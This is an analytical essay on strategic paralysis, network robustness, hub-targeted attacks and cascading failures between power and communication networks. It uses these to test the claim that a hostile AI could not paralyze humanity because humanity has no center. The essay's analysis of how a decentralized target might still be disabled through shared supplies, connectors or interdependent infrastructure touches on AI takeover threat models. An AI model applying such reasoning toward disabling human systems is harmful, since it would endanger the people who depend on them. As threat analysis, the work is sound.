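# Centralized and Decentralized Targets: When Paralysis Works and When Adaptive Systems Recover

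## Strategic paralysis and the claim that it fails against networks

Strategic paralysis means making an opponent unable to act as a whole by disabling a few functions on which the rest depends. The idea comes from military theory, where the older alternatives are annihilation, which destroys the enemy's army, and attrition, which wears it down. In the working definition from *John Boyd and John Warden* (Fadok, 1995), the attacker tries to disable the enemy rather than destroy it, targets its ability to supply and control its war effort, and seeks the largest political result for the least military effort.

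A common objection is that strategic paralysis works only against opponents that have a center. On this view, a network with no headquarters or indispensable leader has no single part whose loss would disable it, and it replaces whatever the attacker removes. Some people extend the argument to AI risk, saying that a hostile AI could not disable humanity because humanity has no headquarters either.

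### Warden and Boyd

The modern idea of strategic paralysis dates from the First World War. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who planned tank operations, compared an army to a body. He argued that an army's strength lies in its organization, which a brain controls, so an attacker who paralyzes the brain stops the body. Airmen adopted the idea quickly because aircraft can fly past an army to reach targets behind it. Between the wars, British and American air planners mostly considered factories and transport as targets. According to Fadok, by the 1990s the target had become command itself, and two US Air Force colonels had supplied the theory.

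John Warden ran the planning staff that drew up an air option against Iraq in 1990. In *The Enemy as a System*, Warden (1995) distinguished between doing enough damage that an enemy decides to give in and making it physically impossible for the enemy to resist. He reserved the term strategic paralysis for the second. To identify targets, he drew five rings, with leadership at the center, followed by "organic essentials" such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure, the population, and the armed forces. The order partly reflects the number of targets, from one or two leaders to a few dozen essential facilities, many roads and factories, and a great many people. An attacker works from the inside out where possible. If he can't reach the leaders, he hits the outer rings to pressure the leaders or leave them without the means to act.

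Timing matters as much as the choice of targets. Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets with about ten aiming points each, or a few thousand points in all. These targets have few backups and are hard to repair. If the attacker hits one or two a day, the defender disperses, shifts his defenses and repairs the damage. If the attacker hits a large share of them at once, which Warden called parallel attack, the defender can't repair them fast enough. Warden's theory therefore already weighs the rate of damage against the rate of repair, and he expected the attacker to be faster.

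John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, focused more on the opponent's mind. He described all decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding, and acting. Someone who goes through the loop faster and less predictably than his opponent changes the situation before the opponent's response arrives, so the response no longer fits. After enough of these mismatches, the opponent becomes confused, then panics, and finally cannot act. Boyd had seen this on a small scale in the air over Korea, where American pilots could switch between maneuvers faster than MiG-15 pilots could.

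Fadok objects that the slower side may not mind being slow. Mao planned in 1938 to beat Japan by prolonging the war, and an opponent who refuses to fight at a fast pace can sometimes win a long war.

Warden's version of strategic paralysis requires the enemy to have a center, but Boyd's doesn't strictly require one. He thought an enemy had many hubs that drew their strength from working together, and he wanted to cut the connections between them, leaving what he called "non-cooperative centers of gravity". Every hub might survive such an attack, but without support from the others.

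Scholars disagree about how often either version has worked in war. Venable (2020), in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict*, holds that most campaigns cited as paralysis also depended on large-scale killing and destruction. She also points out that John Slessor, a British air officer writing between the wars, already believed that an enemy probably had no single center to hit, though London might be an exception.

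### Nodes, links and hubs

A courier firm with one dispatcher and nine riders can be treated as a small network. Each person is a node, and any two people who can phone each other have a link. At first the riders have only the dispatcher's number, so all nine links are hers. This makes her a hub, a node with far more links than most. Everyone can reach everyone else through her, so the giant component (a term coined for large networks, meaning the largest set of nodes still joined to one another) has ten members. If she falls ill, no rider can reach any other, and the giant component shrinks to one.

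Suppose instead that each rider had swapped numbers with the two riders whose districts border his, so that the nine form a ring. This adds nine links. When the dispatcher falls ill, all nine riders are still connected through the ring.

The phone links alone don't determine whether the riders can still deliver parcels, because the dispatcher also decided who went where. The riders could manage without her if each picked up the nearest waiting parcel and handed on anything bound for the next district. Parcels would then cross the city even though nobody had a plan for all of it. This is self-organization, in which parts respond to one another by local rules and produce an orderly pattern that nobody directs. If the riders also learn, as when one finds a bridge shut and tells his neighbors, who change their routes and tell theirs, the firm has become a small complex adaptive system.

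The formal definitions are much the same. Bousquet (2008), in *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization*, follows the complexity theorist John Holland in describing a network of many agents who act at the same time and keep reacting to one another, so that their separate decisions together produce the behavior of the whole. Selzer (2024), in *Taking Cues From Complexity*, adds that the agents differ from one another, that there is no central control, and that the system stays together while it changes.

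### Where the counter-argument comes from

The usual case against paralysis merges two claims, that networks have no center to hit and that they repair themselves.

The best-known source for the idea that networks lack a center is the work of John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt at RAND, an American research institute, who coined the word "netwar" in the early 1990s. RAND's *The Advent Of Netwar* defines it as conflict and crime, short of war, between parties organized more as sprawling "leaderless" networks than as tight hierarchies. *Networks and Netwars* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2001) covers terrorists, criminal gangs, and the protesters against the World Trade Organization. All of these groups can swarm quickly, with small scattered units that converge on a target from several sides, strike, and scatter again. Between strikes, a bomber has little to aim at. Arquilla called a network a "trust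 structure" in an article on the writer Joel Garreau's website, under *Suggested Readings*, and thought cruise missiles were the wrong tool for attacking one.

He and Ronfeldt did not think networks were invulnerable. According to the summary at the head of Wired's *Fighting The Network War*, conventional military power has little chance against a swarm of terrorists, but the pair have a five-point plan for tearing the network apart. Their companion idea of "cyberwar", which Fadok describes at length, is another way to paralyze an opponent, by disrupting the information systems it uses to know who and where it is.

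Fadok anticipated this difficulty, allowing that an enemy with enough redundancy (spare units or routes that exist before the damage) or resilience might have no vulnerable center. He also forecast that as networks replaced hierarchies, Warden's leadership target would matter less and Boyd's advice to break up cooperation would matter more. Attackers would target the sideways channels between units instead of the downward channels from the top.

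*The Starfish and the Spider*, a 2006 business book by Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom, popularized the claim that decentralized organizations repair themselves. A spider dies if its head is cut off, but a starfish has no head and can regrow a lost arm. In some species, the arm can grow into a second starfish. Brafman and Beckstrom sorted organizations the same way, counting the Apaches and file-sharing services among the starfish, and argued that attacking a decentralized organization tends to make it more decentralized. Their analogy includes the ability to replace losses, which netwar does not if it means only the absence of a center. An organization could have no center and still be slow to replace its losses, or have an obvious center and many people ready to fill it.

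Military writers on complexity offer an explanation for the regrowth. Bousquet quotes the biologist Christopher Langton, who held that top-down systems keep running into combinations of events they can't handle, because nobody can plan for every combination. Units that work out their own response from what they see nearby don't have to wait for a plan. Bousquet likens such forces to swarms of bees or ants, which carry on no matter which individual dies. His most concrete example is the Colombian drug trade, which passed to several hundred smaller groups after the authorities broke the Medellín and Cali cartels in the 1990s. Killing or capturing leaders (decapitation) then threatened the trade far less.

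It is worth being careful about what survived there. The two cartels did not. The trade did.

### The argument in six steps

Put together, and extended to humanity, the case looks like this:

1. Paralysis works by removing a few functions that many units need.
2. Hierarchies concentrate those functions in a few places.
3. Distributed networks do not.
4. Distributed networks also replace what they lose.
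5. Humanity is a distributed network.
6. So no attacker can paralyze humanity.

Records of blackouts and other cascades, in which one failure causes the next, provide evidence on whether a few removals can disable many units. Testing the claim that hierarchies concentrate functions requires a measure of concentration, because an organization can take its orders from one office and its food from a thousand farms. Whether distributed networks lack such concentrations is partly a mathematical question, since one can delete a network's nodes in a chosen order and see how large a giant component is left. Warden would have rejected the premise that they do, because he held that every system has an organizing center by definition and that guerrilla organizations fit his five rings well.

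Whether a target can replace its losses depends on how fast new units appear compared with how fast the attacker removes them. Because somebody had to keep count, evidence on these rates can be found in the histories of armed groups that lost their leaders and in campaigns to eradicate a disease or an invasive animal.

The premise about humanity is a factual claim that could be true of people but false of the supplies they depend on. Bousquet raises a similar problem with the Pentagon's plans for networked forces. Units were to act on their own initiative, but all of them would rely on one "Global Information Grid", which a competent enemy would attack.

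Step 6 is an inference, and it depends on an unlisted assumption that the attacker picks a few targets and stops. Paralysis is a strategy for attackers who want to limit how much force they use. An attacker who could strike every part of a target and keep striking would not need to look for its center, and in steps 1 to 4, only the claim about replacement covers that case.

The claim that paralysis fails against networks is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the target survives or that it can still act together. Warden distinguished the two in the case of a single person. He wrote that a body can live on without a working brain but is no longer a "strategic entity", meaning something that runs itself and is free to decide where to go. The courier firm without its dispatcher is a milder example. All nine riders are alive and in touch, and they may even get the parcels delivered, but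 they may not be able to agree to move the business to another city. Bousquet counts stock markets among complex adaptive systems, and a stock market adapts constantly but cannot make decisions as a group.

Of these military writers, Warden comes closest to the case of humanity, in a passage on a whole people rising against an invader so terrible that surrender offers no hope. He conceded that his model may be less useful then, because each person fights as an individual and becomes "a strategic entity unto himself". Such a people may hold out for a long time on whatever resources are at hand, but he thought they could fight this way only in defense.

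## Three ways a target can be centralized

A target can be centralized in its command (who decides), its connections (who can reach whom), or its supplies (what everyone needs to function, such as food, fuel or electricity). Steps 2 and 3 of the argument contrast hierarchies, which concentrate important functions, with distributed networks, which don't. That contrast is less clear than it looks, because a target can be concentrated in one of these ways and dispersed in another.

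### Command, connections and supplies

*Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) uses a British defense definition in which the purpose of command is to give people and organizations a focus, so they can pool their resources and get the result they want. Command is centralized if one person or office provides that focus, and decentralized if each unit chooses its own aim. Connections are centralized if most routes run through a few nodes. Supplies are centralized if many units draw on one source and have no substitute nearby.

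After the courier firm's riders have swapped numbers and the dispatcher has left, each rider decides for himself and the phone links form a ring, so neither command nor connections have a center. But suppose all nine riders buy their petrol at the one station in town that gives them credit. If that station closes, the firm stops within a day or two, even though the station's owner gives no orders and carries no messages.

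The opposite combination is centralized command with dispersed supply, as in an army that obeys one general and lives off the land. Some governments disperse command, as Iran has with its provincial commands, but that doesn't by itself disperse the electricity and fuel those commands use.

The internet has many mixed cases. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* distinguishes technical centralization, where one machine or cable is a single point of failure, from control by one company or country. A large cloud provider has plenty of spare machines, so the failure of any one matters little, but they generally all run the same code under the same control system, and a fault there could cause a widespread failure. Many cryptocurrencies have no central bank, but a few participants hold much of the power to approve transactions. Email has no central server, and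 anyone may run a mail server, but fighting spam has become so laborious that many people leave it to a specialist, which has concentrated the market. Nottingham warns engineers that decentralizing one part of a system often just moves the centralization to another part.

### Baran's three networks

The best-known classification of networks covers only connections. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, was looking for a way to keep several hundred military communications stations in touch after an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), he compared three designs. In a centralized network, every station connects to one switching center, forming a star. A decentralized network consists of several small stars joined into a larger one, perhaps with an extra link or two. In a distributed network, each station connects to its neighbors, as in a grid or a fishing net,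 and no station is a hub.

Baran distinguished decentralized networks from distributed ones, though many people use the two words as synonyms. A decentralized network doesn't always rely on a single point, but an attacker can still end communication across it by destroying a small number of switching centers.

Baran tested the distributed design on a simulated grid of 324 stations. He counted a station as working only if it survived and could still reach the largest connected group of survivors, also called the giant component. He found that a network with about three times the minimum number of links could take a very heavy attack and lose few stations beyond those the weapons destroyed. But past a certain level of damage, the network quickly broke into disconnected groups.

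That result assumed that stations could look for any open route after the attack. Baran also tried giving each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, and communication suffered badly even when the damage was slight. The extra links helped much less if the stations couldn't choose how to use them. He therefore wanted each station to pick routes from local information, with no central control point, and his simulations suggested that this would be efficient. This design dispersed command as well as connections. His simulations did not test supplies, since each station survived or failed independently, as if no two shared a power line.

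### Measuring concentration

Baran's types are pictures, and most real networks fall somewhere between them. The sociologist Linton Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, gave a way to put a number on the difference. Count each node's links, which is called its degree. Subtract each node's degree from the largest degree in the network and add up the differences. Then divide by the largest total that a network of that size could have:

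centralization = sum of (largest degree − each node's degree) ÷ (n − 1)(n − 2)

Here n is the number of nodes. The divisor is the total shortfall in a star, the most unequal network possible. A star's center has n − 1 links and each of the other n − 1 nodes has one, so each falls short of the center by n − 2, for a total of (n − 1)(n − 2). With five nodes, the divisor is 4 × 3 = 12. The index therefore runs from 0, when all nodes have the same number of links, to 1 for a star.

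| Five-node network | Links per node | Sum of differences | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Fork (a star with one arm lengthened) | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Chain | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Ring | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The index measures how far one node stands out from the rest, not how much breaks when that node is lost. If the courier firm's riders are linked in a ring as well as to the dispatcher, she has nine links and each rider has three, so the index is 54 ÷ 72, or 0.75. Yet the riders all stay connected if she is lost. If the firm instead has two dispatchers who phone each other and have four riders each, with no links between riders, the index falls to 32 ÷ 72, or 0.44. This version of the firm is easier to disable despite its lower score, because losing both dispatchers cuts off all eight riders.

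Freeman knew that counting links captures only part of what people mean by centrality. He used degree to measure how active a node can be in communication, but he preferred betweenness for measuring control over communication. Betweenness depends on how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. The middle node of a five-node chain has no more links than the nodes beside it, but everything that passes from one half to the other goes through it. The chain scores about 0.4 on an index built from betweenness, compared with 0.17 on the one built from degree.

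The same arithmetic applies to command and supplies if the links are defined differently. If a link means "buys petrol from", the nine riders and the station form a star and score 1, although the riders' phone network scores 0. The score doesn't measure whether anyone needs the link. If all nine riders ate lunch at the same café, they would also form a star around it, but closing the café wouldn't delay any parcels.

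### The Aztecs, the Incas and the Apaches

The usual historical example comes from Brafman and Beckstrom's book. As Movements' *Aztec collapse* (2007) retells it, Spain conquered the Aztecs and Incas, who had built pyramids and highways, in only two years, then failed for 200 years to conquer the Apaches, who had not built any towns. The Insurrection Papers' *Nant'an* (2015) repeats the anthropologist Tom Nevins's explanation that the Apaches had no headquarters and their leaders could only lead by example.

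Apache command was mostly decentralized. According to Goodwin (1935), each local group of Western Apaches had its own chief, who lacked supreme power and led mainly through prestige and good example. Matthew Babcock's chapter *Peace and War* describes one exception, a leader named Sanaba who governed a large territory in what is now southwestern New Mexico in the 1620s, but most headmen had authority only over a network of related families. They also couldn't commit their followers to a treaty, which Access Genealogy gives as the reason Americans found it so hard to agree on lasting terms with the Apaches. An enemy therefore couldn't capture one leader and have him order everyone else to stop fighting.

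The popular version fits the Aztecs less well, because they replaced their ruler twice in about a year and kept fighting. The Spaniards took Moctezuma captive in November 1519, and he died in captivity in June 1520. His brother Cuitláhuac took over and drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the capital. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac later that year, and Cuauhtémoc then led the defense until the city fell in August 1521.

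Historians now give much of the credit for the victory to the Spaniards' indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. They contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the terrain and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to (Oxford University Press, 2021). Hernán Cortés, the Spanish commander, simplified the story in his letters home. Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (reviewed in The New York Review of Books) tries to correct that.

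Disease also did much of the damage. It certainly weakened the Aztecs before the siege began, but EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says it left them unable to defend themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a siege of more than two months. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and Cortés's forces then cut the aqueduct that supplied its fresh water and blocked the causeways to the shore. The Aztecs were much more vulnerable to losing their water and food than to losing their emperor.

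The Incas are a better case for paralysis through command. Francisco Pizarro seized their ruler, Atahualpa, in November 1532, and Atahualpa's large army did not rescue him. But the empire was just coming out of a civil war, and many of its subject peoples sided with the Spaniards. The Inca state, still headed by a king, also survived the loss of its emperor, its capital and most of its territory. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had set up as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco. When the siege failed, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the northwest. He and his successors ran an independent state there until the Spaniards conquered it in 1572, forty years after they captured Atahualpa.

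The Apache figure of 200 years also has problems. Babcock's *Peace and War* argues that relations between Apaches and Spaniards were mostly peaceful until the 1660s. Apaches raided Spanish missions and villages more heavily during a drought from 1667 to 1672, but officials in Nueva Vizcaya, a province of northern Mexico, did not declare all-out war on them until 1748. *Apache Adaptation to Hispanic Rule* (Babcock 2016) shows that thousands of Apaches settled beside Spanish forts starting in 1786, and that an uneasy peace lasted for more than four decades.

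Supplies were a large part of the reason. At first, the Apaches had varied sources of food: they hunted deer and bison, gathered wild plants such as agave and piñon nuts, and most groups also grew some maize. An enemy couldn't destroy all of that in one place, but a drought could reduce much of it at once. The introduction to *Apache Adaptation to Hispanic Rule* attributes the Apaches' decision to settle to a long regional drought and coordinated attacks by Spanish troops and their Indian allies. Some Apaches also had trouble getting weapons. In Texas, the Comanches and their allies obtained French guns and kept the Lipan Apaches away from the Louisiana trading posts that sold them.

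Spanish officials created this dependence deliberately. In his instructions of 1786, the viceroy, Bernardo de Gálvez, recommended supplying Indians with guns so that they would lose their skill with the bow and depend on Spaniards for powder and repairs. By 1791, according to *Our Catholic Heritage, Volume V*, Apaches who wanted peace had to settle within four leagues of a fort, where they would receive rations until they could raise crops. The Spaniards did not need to find a leader who could surrender for all Apaches. *Ambivalent Compromise* (2016) recounts that Chokonen bands asked for peace in September 1786, and two other groups had done the same by the following spring.

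This dependence was reversible, and in the 1830s most of the Apaches reasserted their independence from Mexico, which had inherited the settlements from Spain. The United States finally subdued them through army campaigns, confinement to reservations, and Apache scouts who tracked other Apaches. Geronimo, the last well-known war leader, surrendered in 1886.

Brafman and Beckstrom describe a different ending, in which the Americans gave cattle to the Apache leaders, who could then reward followers and punish opponents. Apache society became a hierarchy that the government could control. This account oversimplifies a long war, but it fits the Spanish experience in that food gave outsiders an influence over the Apaches that capturing a leader could not.

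Dispersed command probably did help the Apaches, because each peace covered only the people who had agreed to it. But they also lived in small groups on dry land, far from the center of Spanish power, while the Aztecs and Incas were settled farmers with treasure worth stealing. Because the three peoples differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much of the outcome was due to leadership.

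### What steps 2 and 3 need

Step 2 is true of command almost by definition, since a hierarchy is an organization in which a few people decide for the rest. Whether losing those leaders paralyzes the hierarchy depends on how quickly others take over, as the Aztecs did and Atahualpa's generals did not. It is often true of connections too, because subordinates may know one another only through their superiors, but it needn't be true of supplies.

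An attacker can choose what to attack, so a network is protected only if its command, connections and supplies are all dispersed. Defenders of step 3 usually show only that the network has no leader, which establishes that its command is dispersed but not its connections or supplies. A thousand self-governing towns, for example, have no capital to capture but may share infrastructure such as a power grid.

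Having no leader can even encourage this kind of concentration. Nottingham points out that large providers are often cheaper or better, which draws users to them. If each of the nine riders independently looks for the cheapest petrol, they'll all end up at the same station, and nobody is responsible for arranging a second one. Nottingham adds that decentralized systems may be slower to react to system-wide problems.

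The harm from losing a supplier depends on stocks and substitutes. Nottingham suggests asking what stops users from switching to another provider or using several at once. If the riders keep a week's petrol in their garages and there is another station across the river, the closure delays them by an hour. But with a quarter of a tank each and the next station a hundred miles away, all nine stop on the same day, even though each rider is free to decide where to go.

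## What happens to a single network when its best-connected nodes are removed

Percolation theory is the mathematical study of how a network falls apart as it loses nodes. Albert-László Barabási's textbook *Network Science* introduces it with pebbles dropped on randomly chosen crossings of a square grid. Two pebbles on neighboring crossings count as connected. As more pebbles are added, the clusters stay small until, at a certain density, they merge into one that spans the grid. Removing pebbles at random reverses the process. Early losses do little damage, but at a critical point the large cluster breaks into many small ones.

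In a communication network, the large cluster is the giant component, and the critical point is the share of nodes that must be lost before the giant component disappears. The critical point offers a way to test step 3 of the argument against paralysis, at least for connections. If a network doesn't depend on a few well-connected nodes, its giant component should disappear at about the same point whether nodes are lost at random or an attacker picks them.

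### The condition for a giant component

In 1995 the mathematicians Molloy and Reed published a test for whether a large, randomly wired network has a giant component. It uses a ratio, κ (the Greek letter kappa):

κ = mean of the squared degrees ÷ mean degree

A giant component exists if κ is greater than 2.

To see why, imagine following a randomly chosen link to the node at its end. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be reached this way as a node with one, so this method finds well-connected nodes more often than choosing nodes at random would. The nodes it finds have an average degree of κ. One of each node's links has just been followed, which leaves an average of κ − 1 new links to follow. If that average is above one, the search keeps branching until it has covered a sizable share of the network. If it is below one, the search soon runs out of links.

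Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the same condition in another way and used it to work out how much random loss a network can take. Suppose a share f of the nodes fails. Each onward link now leads to a working node with probability 1 − f, so the expected number of usable onward links drops to (κ − 1)(1 − f). The giant component disappears when this number falls to 1, which gives

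critical loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (κ − 1)

where κ is the ratio before any loss.

Because κ uses squared degrees, an unequal network has a higher κ than an equal one with the same number of links. If every node has two links, κ is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the critical loss is zero. Such a network consists of rings, and losing even a small share of the nodes cuts a very long ring into pieces. If half the nodes have one link and half have three, the mean degree is still 2, but the mean squared degree rises to 5, so κ is 2.5. This network can lose a third of its nodes before the giant component disappears.

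In the standard random network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. With an average of 4 links per node, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and the critical loss is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. At that point, 2,500 of 10,000 nodes would remain, with an average of one working link each.

The network loses much of its connectivity before then. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) explains how to calculate the size of the giant component, starting from the fact that a node is outside it only if all its neighbors are. By this method, the giant component of this random network contains about 80 percent of the surviving nodes after half the nodes are lost, but only about 31 percent after 70 percent are lost.

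### Random failures and attacks on hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared a random network with one that has hubs. Both had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of 4 links per node. They grew the second network one node at a time and made each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and left most nodes with few links. In a smaller illustration with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to more than 60 percent of the nodes in the hub network, compared with 27 percent in the random one.

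They then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average distance (the number of links on the shortest path) between the remaining nodes. Deleting 5 percent of the hub network's nodes at random didn't change the distance, but deleting the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the random network, it made little difference which nodes they deleted. The hub network broke into small pieces after they had deleted about 18 percent of its nodes, starting with the best connected.

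Random failures do so little harm because they mostly hit small nodes, which are far more common than hubs. *Network Science* compares this to closing an airport at random. The airport will probably be small, so people can still fly from New York to Tokyo.

Albert and colleagues also tested two real networks. One was a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each itself a network. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent of nodes more than tripled the average distance between nodes, and the map broke up at about 3 percent. The other, a sample of 325,729 web pages, broke up at 6.7 percent.

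Cohen and colleagues explained mathematically why such networks withstand random loss. In many large networks, the number of nodes with a given degree roughly follows a power law, so it falls by a fixed factor each time the degree doubles. Physicists call these networks scale-free. For the Internet the exponent is about 2.5, so nodes with 20 links are nearly six times rarer than nodes with 10. A few nodes still have very high degrees, and the squares of those degrees dominate κ. With this exponent, κ is roughly the cube root of the number of nodes, or 100 for a network of a million. The critical loss is then about 99 percent.

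The dependence on hubs also makes these networks easy to attack. A year later, in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, the same four physicists calculated the effect of removing the best-connected nodes first. With an exponent of 2.5, the top 1 percent of nodes have about 22 percent of the links. In a network of a million nodes, the biggest hub has around 10,000 links, but once the top 1 percent are gone, no node has more than about 22. This lower maximum alone reduces κ from about 100 to less than 5, and the surviving nodes have also lost their links to the hubs.

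If many of the nodes start with only one link, their equation gives a critical loss of about 5.6 percent. Albert and colleagues got a higher figure, 18 percent, partly because every node in their model started with at least two links. The review article *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* puts the critical loss under attack at a few percent across the range of exponents that Cohen's group studied.

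*Network Science* gives estimates for ten real networks. Five of them show how much the results vary:

| Network | Critical loss, random | Critical loss, best-connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 92% | 16% |
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Scientific citations | 96% | 76% |

The Internet's 16 percent comes from a map of 192,244 individual routers, while the earlier 3 percent came from a much coarser map of 6,209 networks. The estimate of the Internet's fragility therefore depends heavily on what counts as a node. The citation network withstands the loss of a much larger share of its nodes than the other networks do, probably because its nodes have so many links on average that the rest stay connected without the hubs.

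### Ranking the nodes again after each removal

If an attacker ranks the nodes by number of links only once, the ranking goes out of date as nodes are removed, because their neighbors lose links. Suppose a node starts with ten links, eight of them to hubs. After the attacker has removed those hubs, the node has only two links left and is hardly worth attacking. In recalculated targeting, the attacker ranks the nodes again after each removal, so the next target is always the node with the most remaining links.

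Recalculating doesn't necessarily slow the attack. If the attacker has a complete map and the network doesn't change, he can work out the whole order in advance and strike all the targets at once, as Warden recommended. But if the survivors are making new links, he has to check the network again before choosing each target, which gives them more time for repairs.

Louzada, Daolio and colleagues (2018) tested a defense against recalculated targeting in *Smart Rewiring for Network Robustness*. They swapped links between nodes without changing how many links each node had, and kept only the swaps that made the network more robust. In 1,000-node model networks with hubs, the giant component then survived until the attacker had removed 52 percent of the nodes. In a network of 1,326 international airports, rerouting about 9 percent of the connections raised robustness, measured as the average size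 of the giant component over the whole attack, by 30 percent.

The hubs in these networks had as many links as before, but more of the ordinary nodes could reach one another without going through a hub, as the courier firm's riders could after they swapped phone numbers. So a network can have hubs without depending on them to stay connected.

### Objections to the model

John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the real Internet's hubs, the routers with the most links, tend to be near the edge, where they collect traffic from many customers. The backbone, on their account, consists of fast routers with fewer links. Destroying a hub at the edge would cut off its own customers but leave most other people connected, whereas the model's hubs are in the middle and hold everything together.

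Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset disputed how common scale-free networks are. If they are right, fewer networks can survive almost any amount of random loss, because that result depends on the power law. But a network can be vulnerable to attack without following a power law. The degrees in the power grid listed above don't follow one, yet the grid breaks up after losing 20 percent of its nodes when the best-connected are removed first, compared with 61 percent when nodes are removed at random.

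*Network Robustness Revisited* points out that the κ test can also fail if a network isn't randomly wired. For example, a network could consist of thousands of villages of 102 people, where everyone knows everyone else in their own village and nobody outside it. Each person has 101 links, so κ is 101, far above 2. But no connected group has more than 102 members, so there is no giant component to destroy.

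Attackers also rarely have the detailed knowledge of the network needed to remove hubs in order. Louzada and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knows the degree of every node. A real attacker would make mistakes, so the critical loss would probably lie between the two columns of the table. It could still be well below the random figure, because even partial information tends to lead attackers to hubs. On the router map, a router chosen at random has about six links on average, while one reached by following a random link has about 38.

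A bigger problem is that a network can stay connected but be of little use, because messages may need too many steps. Cohen and colleagues found that distances within the giant component increase sharply as a network nears its critical point. In a healthy random network, the average distance grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, so 10,000 nodes with four links each average six or seven steps apart. Near the critical point, it grows with the square root, which for 10,000 nodes is 100. The models also leave out failures that spread when surviving nodes become overloaded or when one network depends on another, and these can make the damage much worse.

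It can also be a mistake to treat the lack of a giant component as failure. The isolated villages have none, but they may get along perfectly well if each grows its own food.

Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, conclude that asking whether a network is robust makes sense only after specifying which property should survive what kind of damage. They cite two studies of how ecosystems respond to the loss of species. Denser links went with greater robustness in a food web, where the links show which species eats which, but with less robustness in a network of species that benefit one another.

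### Leaderless networks and their connectors

Step 3 is true of the connections in a network like Baran's grid, where an attacker gains little by choosing targets carefully. But it is not true of all leaderless networks, since the hub network that Albert and colleagues built had no leader and still depended on its hubs.

Resistance movements face a similar problem. Many organize into cells whose members know only one another, so that a prisoner can't betray the rest. These cells would be like the isolated villages, except that they need supplies, money, hiding places and news from elsewhere. Small Wars Journal's *The Connector Problem in Resistance Networks* (2026) argues that many cells come to depend on the people who provide these things, however carefully the movement separates its fighters. One of its examples is the French Resistance, where it says losing a courier frequently caused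 a whole regional network to collapse. The article gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how often this happens or how many movements lose connectors and carry on. But the general claim fits the mathematics, since separate groups can't form a giant component unless something joins them.

A connector may have few contacts. A courier who is the only route between two cells may know just one person in each, so she would score high on Freeman's betweenness measure despite having few links. A movement may therefore depend on a few members even if everyone in it has about the same number of contacts.

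Spare connectors help, but according to an article in Small Wars Journal, each one is another person the authorities might notice. A movement can also keep its couriers and suppliers apart so that one arrest does less damage, but its cells then find it harder to act together or respond quickly. According to the article, dividing a movement this way makes it more likely to survive but limits what it can do.

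## Cascading failures across power, communication and transport

Power grids and communications networks are interdependent, meaning each needs the other to work. Grid operators have to keep generation and consumption equal from one second to the next. They use a communications network to collect measurements from distant substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, and to send instructions back. If a substation fails, the communications equipment it powers may stop, and other substations that rely on that equipment for instructions may then fail.

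*Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) gives a small example with four substations and three routers, which pass messages to and from a control center. One substation fails, and the router it powers goes down. Without that router, two more substations lose their instructions and fail, and a second router loses its route to the control center. The third router then has no power and the last substation has no path to the generator, so all seven are out. If the substations could have run without instructions, the first failure would not have stopped any other substation.

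A power grid and a phone network might therefore each survive heavy losses on its own, yet fail together.

### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what happens when the networks are large. In their model, networks A and B have the same number of nodes. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner works without the other. A node also has to belong to its own network's giant component, because the model treats smaller fragments as useless. The cascade then goes like this:

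1. Remove some of A's nodes at random, along with their partners in B.
2. Find the nodes in A that this has cut off from A's giant component. Drop them and their partners.
3. Those losses have also broken links in B, so drop every node cut off from B's giant component, again with its partner.
4. Return to A and repeat until neither network loses anything more.

Damage keeps spreading between the two networks because their links are arranged differently. A node with many links in network A may depend on a node in network B that is connected to the rest of B by a single link.

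For two randomly wired networks with the same average number of links, their equations reduce to

W = p × (1 − e^(−kW))²

where W is the share of node pairs still working at the end, p is the share that survived the initial damage, k is the average number of links per node in each network, and e is about 2.718. The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to a working node. The square is there because a node needs such a link in both networks. Without the square, this is the equation for a single network.

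If p falls below 2.4554 ÷ k, the only solution is W = 0, which means both networks have collapsed. A single network collapses only when p falls below 1 ÷ k. With an average of four links per node, an initial loss of about 39 percent destroys both networks, compared with 75 percent for a single network.

The coupled pair also collapses more suddenly than a single random network, whose giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing as it loses nodes. At the pair's critical point, about 31 percent of the nodes still work, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves none working.

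Suppose each network has 10,000 nodes with four links on average, and 4,000 pairs fail at the start. The equations give the following course, where each round is one pass through one of the networks:

| Round | Pairs still working (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 |
| 1 | 5,270 |
| 2 | 4,350 |
| 4 | 3,640 |
| 8 | 2,980 |
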